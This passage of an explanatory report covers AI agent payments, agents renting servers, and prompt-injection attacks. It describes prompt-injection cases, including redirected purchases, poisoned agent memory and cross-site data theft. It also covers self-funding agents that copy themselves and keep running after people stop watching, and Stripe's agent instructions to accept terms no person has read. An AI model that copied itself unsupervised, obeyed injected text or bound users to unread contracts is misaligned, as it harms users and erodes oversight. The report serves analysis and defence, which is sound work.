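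### How much agents are paying

Harvey reports that agents have settled over $73 million across 176 million transactions. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) repeats the figures and says they cover May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment was about 41 cents, but the median was between 1 and 10 cents, so some much larger payments must raise the average. Keyrock did the research with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which have a commercial interest in agent payments.

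Payments on a public ledger are easy to count but can also be faked. At Harvey's figure for network costs, someone could make a service look busy by sending 10,000 one-cent payments between their own wallets for about a dollar. Artemis tries to filter out such wash trading. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter classed an average of 64 percent of x402 transactions as "gamed" from November 2025 to February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Artemis doesn't publish its full method because projects could use it to evade the filter, so outsiders can't check how many genuine payments it excludes.

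| Figures from | Covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41¢ |
| Coinbase | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30¢ |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 21, 2026, filtered | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14¢ |

The Coinbase figures come from TFTC, a news site. Visa's filtered dollar total is about a fifth of Keyrock's over nearly the same period. Filtering doesn't explain the whole difference, because Coinbase's total is also $23 million below Keyrock's. Visa also puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of 14 cents.

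Visa and Artemis also estimate that roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90 percent of the filtered spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Sellers are also concentrated. In April 2026, Li and colleagues found 13,760 paid services in x402's public catalogue, 77.5 percent of them from a single domain.

Monthly x402 volume has also fallen, which cumulative totals don't show. x402's homepage at one point advertised about 75 million transactions worth $24 million over 30 days, according to the cryptocurrency exchange LCX. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* uses Artemis data to put the monthly figure at 2.89 million transactions averaging 52 cents, or about $1.5 million, with volume down 77 percent from its peak. MPP is smaller still, with Visa counting about $25,000 in payments in its first few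 weeks, from mid-March 2026.

EMARKETER forecasts that Visa will handle nearly $7 trillion of American transactions in a year. At that rate, Visa would handle even Keyrock's total for all agents in between five and six minutes.

Some of the genuine payments may have little to do with AI agents, since ordinary scripts can also use x402. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes a study of 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million. The researchers said their classifications did not establish what the payments were for, and the totals are little evidence that sellers delivered anything.

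### What a valid signature proves

An x402 signature proves that software with access to the private key approved a specific payment to a specific address. The signature is equally valid whether the user asked for the purchase, the agent misread the request, or a seller misled the agent.

Li and colleagues tested how easily a seller could influence an agent's choice of service. They asked three language models to pick services from a copy of an x402 catalogue, after adding to each category one listing with a description written to attract the models. The models chose the added listing in 69 to 72 percent of decisions. When the researchers instead added five realistic listings under different names, the models picked one of them 60 percent of the time. The effect was much weaker in crowded categories, and newer models may be harder to sway. If an agent then bought from such a seller, the payment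 itself would be valid.

Asking the user to approve each purchase would catch some of these mistakes, but for a three-cent request the user's time is worth more than the payment. A spending cap on the wallet limits the loss but doesn't show that the user wanted any particular item.

Mandates provide better evidence, within limits. Suppose the user signs a mandate for one small DigitalOcean server at no more than $6, and the agent rents one in Frankfurt when the user needed New York. The purchase meets every signed condition. The user could have specified the region, disk image, backups and login method, but that would have meant doing most of the agent's job. Signing the finished order is quicker, but the signature's value as evidence then depends on how carefully the user read the order.

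Visa acknowledges that when an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't clear whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible. Its dispute rules assume purchases made at human speed, usually with one clear order to examine. If a user who paid in stablecoin asks for a refund, the seller can point to a valid signature.

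## 2026: agents open cloud accounts and rent servers

With x402, an agent can buy a weather forecast without opening an account, but most cloud companies won't rent out a server that way. They want a customer they can bill every month and contact if something goes wrong. In the spring of 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe released a protocol that lets an agent open such an account for a person who already uses Stripe. Two months earlier, a project called Conway had offered servers to any agent with money in its wallet, without asking who owned the agent.

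### An account that Stripe vouches for

Cloudflare hosts websites and programs on its own network and registers domain names. To put a finished website online there, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token, which people used to arrange by hand. Cloudflare (2026) announced on April 30 that agents could now obtain all three. The user installs Stripe's command-line program with an add-on called Stripe Projects, logs in to Stripe and tells an agent what to build. The rest goes like this:

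1. The agent requests a catalogue of services and gets back structured data listing what each provider sells.
2. It picks a service that fits the user's request, such as registering a domain, and runs a command to add it.
3. Stripe sends the request to Cloudflare and vouches for the user's identity. If the service costs money, Stripe includes a payment token, which stands in for the card, so the agent never handles the card number.
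4. Cloudflare looks for an existing account under the user's email address. If it finds none, it creates one immediately. If it finds one, the user has to grant access through OAuth, a standard way of letting one program into an account without giving it the password.
5. Cloudflare returns an API token. Stripe's program stores the token, and the agent uses it to put the website online.

Stripe lists more than 60 providers in its documentation. In June, Banna counted 49 in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. The providers include hosting companies such as Fly.io, Railway and Render, but not DigitalOcean, so an agent using this route would have to rent its small server elsewhere. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* reported that the three largest cloud providers, AWS, Azure and Google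 Cloud, offered nothing comparable at the time.

Stripe's assurance about a user shows that somebody logged in to a Stripe account, but it may be weak evidence of who that person is. Stripe's terms allow it to verify a user's identity but don't require it to. A paid plan also needs a card or bank account, so a bank has probably checked the customer. A free plan needs no payment method, so the only evidence may be a login and an email address.

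Cloudflare also says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol. For example, a company that makes a coding agent could open Cloudflare accounts for its own users. Cloudflare would then rely on that company's checks, which might be better or worse than Stripe's.

### The steps left to a person

According to InfoQ, a person must still log in to Stripe, accept the terms of service, set up payment, and decide whether to merge the agent's code into the project. The last step is a practice of software teams and not part of the protocol.

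The second is doubtful too. Cloudflare says a person must accept its terms, but Stripe's program has a setting that accepts a provider's terms without showing a prompt. *Stripe Projects*, a copy of the instructions Stripe writes for agents, tells an agent to run the command again with that setting if the terms are holding it up, so the agent can commit its user to a contract that no person has read.

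The same instructions are stricter about logging in. If Stripe's program needs a browser login, they require the agent to ask the user, because it can't log in itself. The user only has to do this once. Stripe recommends logging in, connecting the providers and adding a payment method before starting the agent, to avoid browser pop-ups while it works. After that, the agent may be able to buy from several companies without interrupting the user. A provider account stays connected until somebody removes it.

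Under Stripe's terms for developers (2026), users are responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The provider may receive the user's name and email address along with the payment token, so it knows whom to bill.

Cloudflare's demonstration video seems to show an agent buying the wrong domain. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that the user had asked for superseal.club and the agent had bought superseal.cc. Nothing in the protocol could have caught this, because superseal.cc was a real domain and the user had a valid account and a way to pay. Patrick Hughes, a developer also quoted by InfoQ, had listed buying the wrong domain among the likely failures and noted that such purchases "do not unwind".

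The instructions may also narrow the user's choices. Stripe tells agents to check its catalogue first and not to send users to sign up for a service by hand. This saves work, but an agent asked to find a cheap server might never mention DigitalOcean, even if it had the best price.

### A hundred dollars per provider

By default, Stripe limits an agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider. In an example from Stripe's documentation, three providers could therefore charge a total of $300 a month. To keep total spending within $100, a user has to set limits for each provider that add up to that amount.

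The default would still help in some cases. Hughes imagined an agent that gets stuck retrying a failed request, pays each time, and turns a $5 job into a $400 bill by morning. Under the default, a single provider could charge only $100 of that.

The limit's main weakness is that the agent might be able to raise it. According to Stripe's command reference, the user changes the limit with a command in the same program that the agent uses to buy things, and the reference describes no separate approval for raising it. An agent with permission to run any command in that program might therefore be able to run this one, which would make the $100 a sensible default but not an enforced limit. The user could prevent this by blocking that command.

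Cloudflare's planned wallets for agents avoid the problem. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an account wallet for a person and virtual wallets for that person's agents. An agent can make small payments for data and content without asking, but the account wallet's owner sets its spending limit.

### A wallet and no account

Other companies have dropped the account requirement altogether. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) promotes lnget, a payment tool for agents, with the words "No signup, no API key, no identity required." The company develops software for the Lightning Network, a system built on Bitcoin in which two parties can exchange many small payments quickly and record only the opening and closing balances on Bitcoin's ledger. lnget fetches data from the web like any other command-line downloader and pays automatically if the seller charges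 for it.

Conway applies the same idea to servers. Sigil Wen, a technologist and Thiel Fellow, presented the project in February 2026. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes Conway Cloud as a marketplace that accepts stablecoin for Linux servers and access to language models, and requires no account or know-your-customer check. Automaton, the project's agent for buying these services, is open source, so anyone can run a copy.

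Someone has to start an Automaton and put the first money in its wallet. According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, the first run opens a set-up program that creates the wallet, obtains API keys and configures the agent. Once it is set up and funded, the agent wakes at regular intervals, which developers call a heartbeat, and checks its tasks and balance. When the balance runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential work, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

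Suppose an agent has a balance of B dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day. If it spends more than it earns, it will last

T = B/(c − r)

days. With $30 in the wallet and costs of $2 a day, it would last 15 days without any income and 30 days if it earned a dollar a day. Automaton can also start a "child", a second agent with a wallet that the parent fills. If the parent gives away half its money and neither agent earns anything, each will last half as long, so copying buys no extra running time unless the copies can find paying work.

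An Automaton can edit its own code while it runs, so an instruction in that code to stop when its money runs out would not be enough to stop it. The agent stops because it can no longer pay for a server or a model. In this respect, a wallet is a better spending limit than Stripe's default, because an agent with $20 in its wallet can't spend $21 unless it earns or receives more.

| | Through Stripe | Through Conway |
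|---|---|---|
| What the seller knows | The user's Stripe identity, usually a name and email address | A wallet address |
| How the agent pays | Token for the user's card or bank account | Stablecoin |
| Limit on spending | $100 a month per provider, unless changed | The wallet's balance |
| If the agent buys the wrong thing | The user owes the money and can complain to the provider | The wallet has already paid |
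| What stops the agent | The user, Stripe or the provider | An empty wallet, or Conway |

Conway doesn't ask for names, but it is an intermediary and could refuse to serve a particular wallet. If it resells other firms' servers and models, those firms could presumably cut it off too. Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale.

### Alby's agent and its child

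The best-known report of an agent renting a real server with its own wallet concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message as they would a colleague. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* traces it to November 2025, when its developer published it as Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. By February 15, 2026, according to Willison (2026), 600 people had contributed to the code and 196,000 had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

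That month Alby, a company that makes Bitcoin wallet software, publicised an experiment with an OpenClaw agent. The agent rented a virtual server from LNVPS, paid over the Lightning Network, and set up a "child" agent on it. It then bought credits from PayPerQ, which sells access to language models, so that the child had a model to run on. Alby (2026) called this the first autonomous AI purchase recorded at either company.

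The only confirmation from outside Alby is second-hand. *First AI-to-AI Purchase*, in MyClaw's newsletter for OpenClaw users, reports that the seller of the credits called this its first documented sale to an agent acting autonomously. A seller can confirm that it received a payment and delivered the credits, but it would see much the same thing if a person had typed the commands, so it would have to rely on someone else's account that the agent had acted alone.

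MyClaw also says that no person approved the purchases or entered payment details. This may well be true, but a person had set up the agent to make them. In Alby's guide, *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw*, the user connects the wallet to the agent and can give it a budget. Alby has an obvious commercial interest in the story. The term "AI-to-AI" in the newsletter's title is also misleading, because the agent bought from two ordinary businesses.

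The report is still plausible. The AI Security Institute's tests in 2025 had already found that models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, at least in simulation. Alby's experiment suggests that one agent did both once with real sellers, using a person's wallet and with a person's encouragement. It provides little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, or whether it would do this without being set up for it.

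### The dispute over self-funding agents

Wen makes much larger claims for Automaton. In an X post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he announced it as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". He also called it the start of "Web 4.0" and "the birth of superintelligent life". What's New in Publishing's *Web 4.0 Has Been Declared. Here’s What Publishers Need to Know* (2026) points out that Web 4.0 is a thesis about AI systems taking part in the economy, and that no internet standard has changed.

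Wen's underlying argument is more modest. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that login pages and API key forms are left over from a web made for people, and that they stop a capable model from doing things it could otherwise do. If it has a wallet and sellers accept stablecoin, he says, the model can rent a machine, publish software, buy a domain and pay for its own inference without a person approving every step. He calls this giving AI "write access to the world".

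Bankless adds a practical reason to want such an agent. An OpenClaw agent uses a paid model every time it wakes, so an owner who leaves it on overnight may find a large bill in the morning. An agent that covered its own costs would spare the owner that bill, and it would shut down on its own if nobody paid for its work.

Income is a poor test of whether an agent should keep running, because money from a scam can pay a server bill as well as money from honest work. Conway anticipated this problem and gave Automaton written rules that put avoiding harm to people above the agent's own survival and allow it to earn money only through honest work. The agent isn't supposed to be able to edit these rules.

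In *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, the research group COAI doubts that agents would follow the rules. It argues that an agent running out of money has an incentive to break them, and that declaring a system's values is not enough to make it safe, particularly if it rewrites its own code. The group bases this on experiments in which other models learned to deceive when they had autonomy and a goal connected to survival. These results are a reason for concern about Automaton, but they are not evidence of anything an Automaton has done.

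Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." According to Bankless, he objected that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. He wants Ethereum to limit what agents can do with money instead of helping them run unsupervised.

The server job shows what he means by a feedback loop. If an agent forgets to destroy the $6 server at the end of the week, the account holder will eventually see a charge and ask about it. But if the agent pays for the server from its own earnings, nobody gets a bill, and the server can stay up until the money runs out. A more serious mistake, such as misunderstanding what it was supposed to sell, can continue in the same way.

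Nader Dabit, a well-known developer in the cryptocurrency industry, defended the project by arguing that the field has always advanced through odd experiments that nobody understood at first. This is true, but it doesn't really answer Buterin, who could accept the experiment if somebody were watching it and able to stop it. The Bankless writer's view is close to Buterin's, and he or she would like to see Automaton tested in a controlled setting.

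Much of the disagreement comes from treating approval of each purchase and oversight of the agent as the same thing. Wen has a good case that a person shouldn't have to approve every three-cent purchase, but that doesn't mean the agent should have no owner who reads the accounts. If Cloudflare's virtual wallets work as described, they would let an agent pay all day without asking for approval, using a known person's money and staying within that person's limit.

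### Copying 50 kilobytes

Automaton copies itself by design, but an ordinary OpenClaw agent could also do so fairly easily. In 2023, the worry about autonomous replication was mostly that models would steal their own weights. An OpenClaw agent would not need to, because its model stays on the servers of whichever company sells access to it. The program that runs the agent is free to download, and a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, describe its character, its instructions and what it has been doing. Copying the agent takes only those files, a server and paid access to a model. This has been called "personality self-replication" since March 2026, although RepliBench had considered the same route a year earlier.

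A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, uploading the weights would take more than nine days, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the text files.

Copying of this kind can be harmless. A user might ask her agent to set up a second agent on DigitalOcean through her account, to handle her email while the first writes code. This is the same as the server job, with some extra installation at the end, and she can delete the copy whenever she likes. Copying would become a problem if copies kept running after people had stopped monitoring them, and then made more copies.

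If that happened often enough, something like natural selection would follow. The files change as an agent works, so the copies would gradually differ. Those that were better at staying online, or more inclined to copy themselves, would become more common, even if nobody intended it and the agents had no real desire to survive.

The likely harm is closer to that of a computer virus than to that of a powerful AI system escaping its developer. Unsupervised agents might send spam, run scams and use up computing power that other people pay for. People do all of this already, but agents could do it more cheaply.

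### What a copy costs to run

The server is the cheap part of running an agent. LumaDock, a hosting company, says OpenClaw needs at least 512 megabytes of memory and recommends 2 gigabytes for one user. DigitalOcean's $6 machine has 1 gigabyte, which meets the minimum but not the recommendation. Some hosts have free plans.

The model costs more. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour, which makes 1,440 times in a 30-day month, and each time does about as much work as one short OSWorld task. The table below takes the cost of such a task from Aggarwal and colleagues' tests. If s is the monthly price of the server and m the cost of the model each time the agent wakes, the monthly cost is

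C = s + 1,440m

| Model | Each time the agent wakes | Per month, with a $6 server |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.01 | $20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.11 | $164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.71 | $1,028 |

An idle agent would cost less than this, and one doing long jobs would cost far more. The cheapest row is also a little misleading, because Luna did much worse than the other two on those short tasks and might not be able to keep a server running, let alone a business.

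A user with a credit card could easily afford the costs in the first two rows, and may already be paying for an agent like this. A copy with no owner has to earn the money itself. People have tried letting agents trade on prediction markets, take odd jobs and issue their own cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts lose money, and reported successes are hard to check, partly because some of the people reporting them sell guides on how to do it.

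The market for these agents' services is small so far. Artemis counted about $1.5 million a month in x402 payments. If all of that had gone to self-supporting agents, it would have kept roughly 9,000 of them running at the middle price in the table. This is only a rough indication of scale, since agents can also earn money in other ways that could support more of them. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, which would allow more copies for the same money.

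### Where somebody could step in

Copies spread only if each agent, on average, produces more than one that lasts. Suppose an agent sets up n copies before it stops, and each has a probability q of lasting long enough to do the same. The number of agents grows if

R = nq

is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If each agent makes three copies and 70 percent of them fail early, R is 0.9 and the agents die out. If 65 percent fail, R is 1.05 and their number slowly grows. Hosts, model sellers and payment companies therefore don't have to catch every copy, and small improvements by each of them could decide the outcome.

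The company that sells access to the model is in the strongest position to stop an agent. An OpenClaw agent needs a reply from a model for every step, so it can't continue if the seller refuses its requests. If the seller blocked an API key, all the copies sharing that key would stop at once. Often, though, the seller isn't the model's developer. PayPerQ, which Alby's agent bought from, resells other companies' models, so PayPerQ would have to cut off an agent that used its service.

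An agent could also change models if one company refuses to serve it, since another may accept it. If a model's weights are public, several hosts may offer it. An agent could in principle run such a model itself, but a model good enough for this work generally needs a much bigger machine than the $6 server, so the agent would need more income.

A host can switch off an agent's server, but it may have trouble telling which server that is. An agent that contacts a language model every half hour looks much like a customer-service chatbot or any other small program that uses AI, and most of those belong to paying customers. Hosts could look more closely at servers that call models very often, but this would annoy some legitimate customers. Finding the agent is much easier when the host knows who rents the server and can write to ask what it is for. A host that sells to anonymous wallets can't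 do this.

Payment companies can stop an agent's purchases when the money passes through them. Stripe's terms let it suspend a user at any time and for any reason, which would stop an agent from buying through Stripe. Circle can freeze USDC in a particular wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze funds, so it would be up to the sellers to stop an agent that pays over the Lightning Network.

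Shutting down a large group of agent copies once may not be enough. In 2021, police in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a malicious program that infected computers around the world, but it was spreading again within a year. The criminals behind Emotet wanted it back, whereas abandoned agents might have no one to restart them, or enthusiasts might restart them for fun.

Alby's experiment covered the technical steps, since its agent obtained a server and a paid model for another agent, but the rest has not been measured well. Researchers could give an agent a wallet with a small balance in a closed test and see whether it could set up a copy and keep it running for a week on what the two earned. They would also need to give agents ordinary work and count how often one tried to copy itself without being asked.

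## 2025 and 2026: attacks through web pages, messages and memory

An agent shopping for a server has to read pages that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. An attacker who succeeds can misuse any account or wallet the agent controls. In Anthropic's tests of Claude as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time in August 2025. In July 2026, none succeeded against the company's newest model with its strongest safeguards on. This is progress, but the two tests used different attacks, and changing the attacks can raise the measured success rate against a model more than tenfold.

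### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because the model reads web pages in the same context as the user's request. Chen and colleagues call software environments "mixed-trust by default" because the same stream of observations may contain the user's intentions, harmless page content and text that an attacker controls.

Developers mark where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and they train the model to give the user's words more weight. But the model only learns this from training, and nothing in it enforces the distinction. Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a name field and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such second channel, because it has to read a page's text,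 including any instructions in it, to understand the page.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. If a form tells visitors to choose a region before continuing, the agent should choose one. It has to judge which instructions are part of its task, and an attacker will try to write instructions that seem to be part of it.

### A redirected purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest small server in New York and rent it for a week. The agent opens a page that compares hosting companies, and the scaffold adds the page's text to the context. An attacker has written on the page, perhaps in a reader's comment and perhaps in text invisible to people, that the best offer is now on another site. The model treats this as useful information and goes to the other site, where it finds a listing with the right size, region and price. It pays for the server, which doesn't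 exist.

The attacker didn't need to own the comparison page or know anything about the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that one malicious passage on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker can use email to choose a particular victim, by sending a message and waiting for the agent to open the inbox. An agent drafting replies might then find an instruction to forward the user's other emails.

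A signed-in browser makes this worse. Browsers normally follow the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that works across tabs can read data from both sites. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. *9 Best AI Browsers of 2025*, from Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. A single malicious link could direct the agent to take data from connected services such as Gmail.

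Some pages deceive an agent without hidden instructions. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave agents harmless requests that led to dangerous places, including mock phishing sites, which try to collect passwords. An agent failed only if it did something harmful on the site, not if it merely visited. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 75.0 percent of the 64 phishing tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 57.8 percent.

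These rates overstate how often the agents failed in a single run, because a task counted as a failure if the agent failed in any of three runs. If the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, 57.8 percent over three runs would correspond to 25 percent in one, which is still high. The researchers found that the models were cautious mostly in the first few steps and seldom later, so they may miss a dangerous page that appears late in a task. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

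### From 23.6 percent to zero

In August 2025, Anthropic tested a pilot version of its Chrome extension with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them. The programmer Simon Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate".

By November, Anthropic had built a stronger test in which an automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Its attacks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards.

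Anthropic then collected better attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, these attacks succeeded against the same Opus 4.5 17.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 16.7 percent with the best safeguards of November 2025. Anthropic had also changed the grading and turned on the model's extended reasoning, so the comparison isn't exact, but the rise from 1.4 to 16.7 percent is probably due more to the attacks than to the grading. The newest models resisted every attack in the older test even without safeguards, and Anthropic retired that test.

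The current browser test has 129 environments, and the attacker gets ten attempts in each. A program inside the environment checks whether the injection worked. Anthropic tested each model without added safeguards and then with "auto mode", which adds two. Probes scan incoming content for injected instructions, and a classifier program blocks actions it categorizes as dangerous. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on.

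| Model | Attempts that succeeded, bare model | Environments with any success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Mythos 5 is much more capable than Sonnet 5, but without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often.

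Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 percent, by the 3/n rule also used for Ling and colleagues' x402 defences. This assumes that the ten attempts in each environment are independent, which they aren't. If each environment is counted once, the limit is about 2.3 percent.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic says its attackers could refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but it doesn't say whether they could practise against auto mode. An attacker who studied that defence might do better. But the attackers in the test also had advantages over real ones, who usually can't see the user's set-up and risk being noticed with every failed attempt.

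### Different tests, different winners

Anthropic's card also reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks meant to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. They were chosen because they worked on several models, and they don't adapt to the model being tested. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

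PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports less flattering results. PromptArmor hid attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.4 percent. The rate was 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, with margins of error of about four points for these three. Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4 percent. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to publish alarming numbers, just as model developers have a reason to publish reassuring ones.

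| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, known to work on several models | 0.2% per attempt |
| Desktop programs | Software attacker trained on the same 14 scenarios | 0.54% per attempt |
| Web browsing | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 3.70% per attempt |
| FrontierBreach | Generated from patterns in real attacks | 10.0% |

Anthropic ran its three tests without extra safeguards. The results in the last column vary, so a claim that a model resists some percentage of attacks means little unless the reader knows which attacks were tested.

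Most developers publish less than Anthropic does. A VentureBeat comparison in May 2026 found that OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks through connected services, and that Google published no injection rates for its Gemini 3 models. Google does test its browsing agent, and its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an imitation web of thousands of simulated sites. The agent requests a real address and a hidden intermediary supplies a copy, because a model that noticed a strange address might suspect a test and behave differently.

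### What repetition does to a low rate

The pass@10 formula from RepliBench also applies to repeated attacks. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. Attacks seem to succeed fairly easily in some situations and hardly ever in others, however often the attacker tries.

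Opus 5's browser results follow the same pattern. Attacks succeeded in 3.7 percent of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have broken about 40 of the 129 environments, but only 11 broke, and in those the attacks worked more than 40 percent of the time. The average rate therefore overstates the risk for most pages built like these, which would be fairly safe, and understates it for the weak ones, which an attacker who found them could exploit repeatedly.

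An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on where it works. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

A single user may never face 100 attempts, since most web pages aren't hostile, but the attacker cares about how many agents read the page. If N agents read it and each has a probability p of obeying, the expected number of victims is Np, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 0.2 percent, a page that 50,000 agents read would redirect about 100 purchases. If each purchase were a $6 server, the total would be $600, which may not be worth the trouble. The total would rise to $50,000 if each redirected agent could send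 $500.

### Memory and wallets

An injection on a web page normally stops affecting the agent when the job ends and the scaffold discards the context. But many agents keep notes between jobs, such as the user's preferences, and the scaffold adds these to later prompts. If an attacker gets a false note saved among them, the attack can continue long after the page has gone.

Akamai describes a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, that let attackers plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The attack used cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Atlas users were logged in to ChatGPT by default, so attackers could add the instructions without having to manipulate the model first. The model later read the instructions as part of its own memory, which Akamai says could lead to malicious code running on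 command.

A false note stored in an agent's memory is harder to catch than a hostile page. A filter that scans web content may not scan the agent's own notes, and there is some reason for the model to rely on them, because most of them are true. If the agent misbehaves on an ordinary page, the user has no obvious place to look for the cause. An OpenClaw agent keeps its history in text files, so copying the agent also copies the false note. An agent that talks to many people but has only one memory could carry a stranger's note into another person's job.

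If this agent had a wallet and the false note listed the attacker's address as the hosting company's new payment address, the agent would sign a valid payment to the attacker each time the bill came due. The attacker wouldn't need the private key. An x402 signature would prevent changes to the recipient and the amount, but that doesn't help if the agent has the wrong recipient.

The loss depends on three things besides the chance p that the attack succeeds. Let A be the amount the agent sends each time, k the number of payments before somebody notices, and r the share the user gets back. The expected loss is

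E = p × k × A × (1 − r)

Cardholders can dispute charges, so r could be close to 1 for a card. It is usually close to 0 for a confirmed stablecoin transfer, because irreversible payment removes the main remedy once somebody has noticed. Memory raises k. With p at 1 percent and four monthly payments of $50, the expected loss is $2 in stablecoin, or 20 cents on a card if 90 percent is recovered. A user who is hit loses $200 in stablecoin or $20 on the card.

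Incidents outside the laboratory are hard to check. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* repeats a claim by the security company Obsidian that prompt injection caused a large financial firm's customer service agent to leak account data for weeks, and that the firm paid millions of dollars in fines. Obsidian doesn't name the firm. The leak could plausibly have lasted weeks, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction may otherwise keep working normally.

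### What the defences cost

Training is the most direct defence. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic exposes Claude to prompt injections in simulated web content during training and rewards it for handling them correctly. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to a library for training later models.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks, chosen because the original model had failed them. At worst, the copy with the bigger training set failed 19 of the 40 tasks and the other copy failed 11. The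 same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to keep rewording it.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the difficult tasks. The agent completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 percent before the training.

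Filters can disrupt an agent's work much more. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, along with whatever the agent needed from it. In one test it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.19 percent of its tasks. If one page in 10,000 is hostile and a filter wrongly flags one ordinary page in 100, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and users will soon learn to dismiss the warnings. Anthropic's probes warn the model instead of removing the page. A false alarm therefore does less harm, but the malicious text stays in the context.

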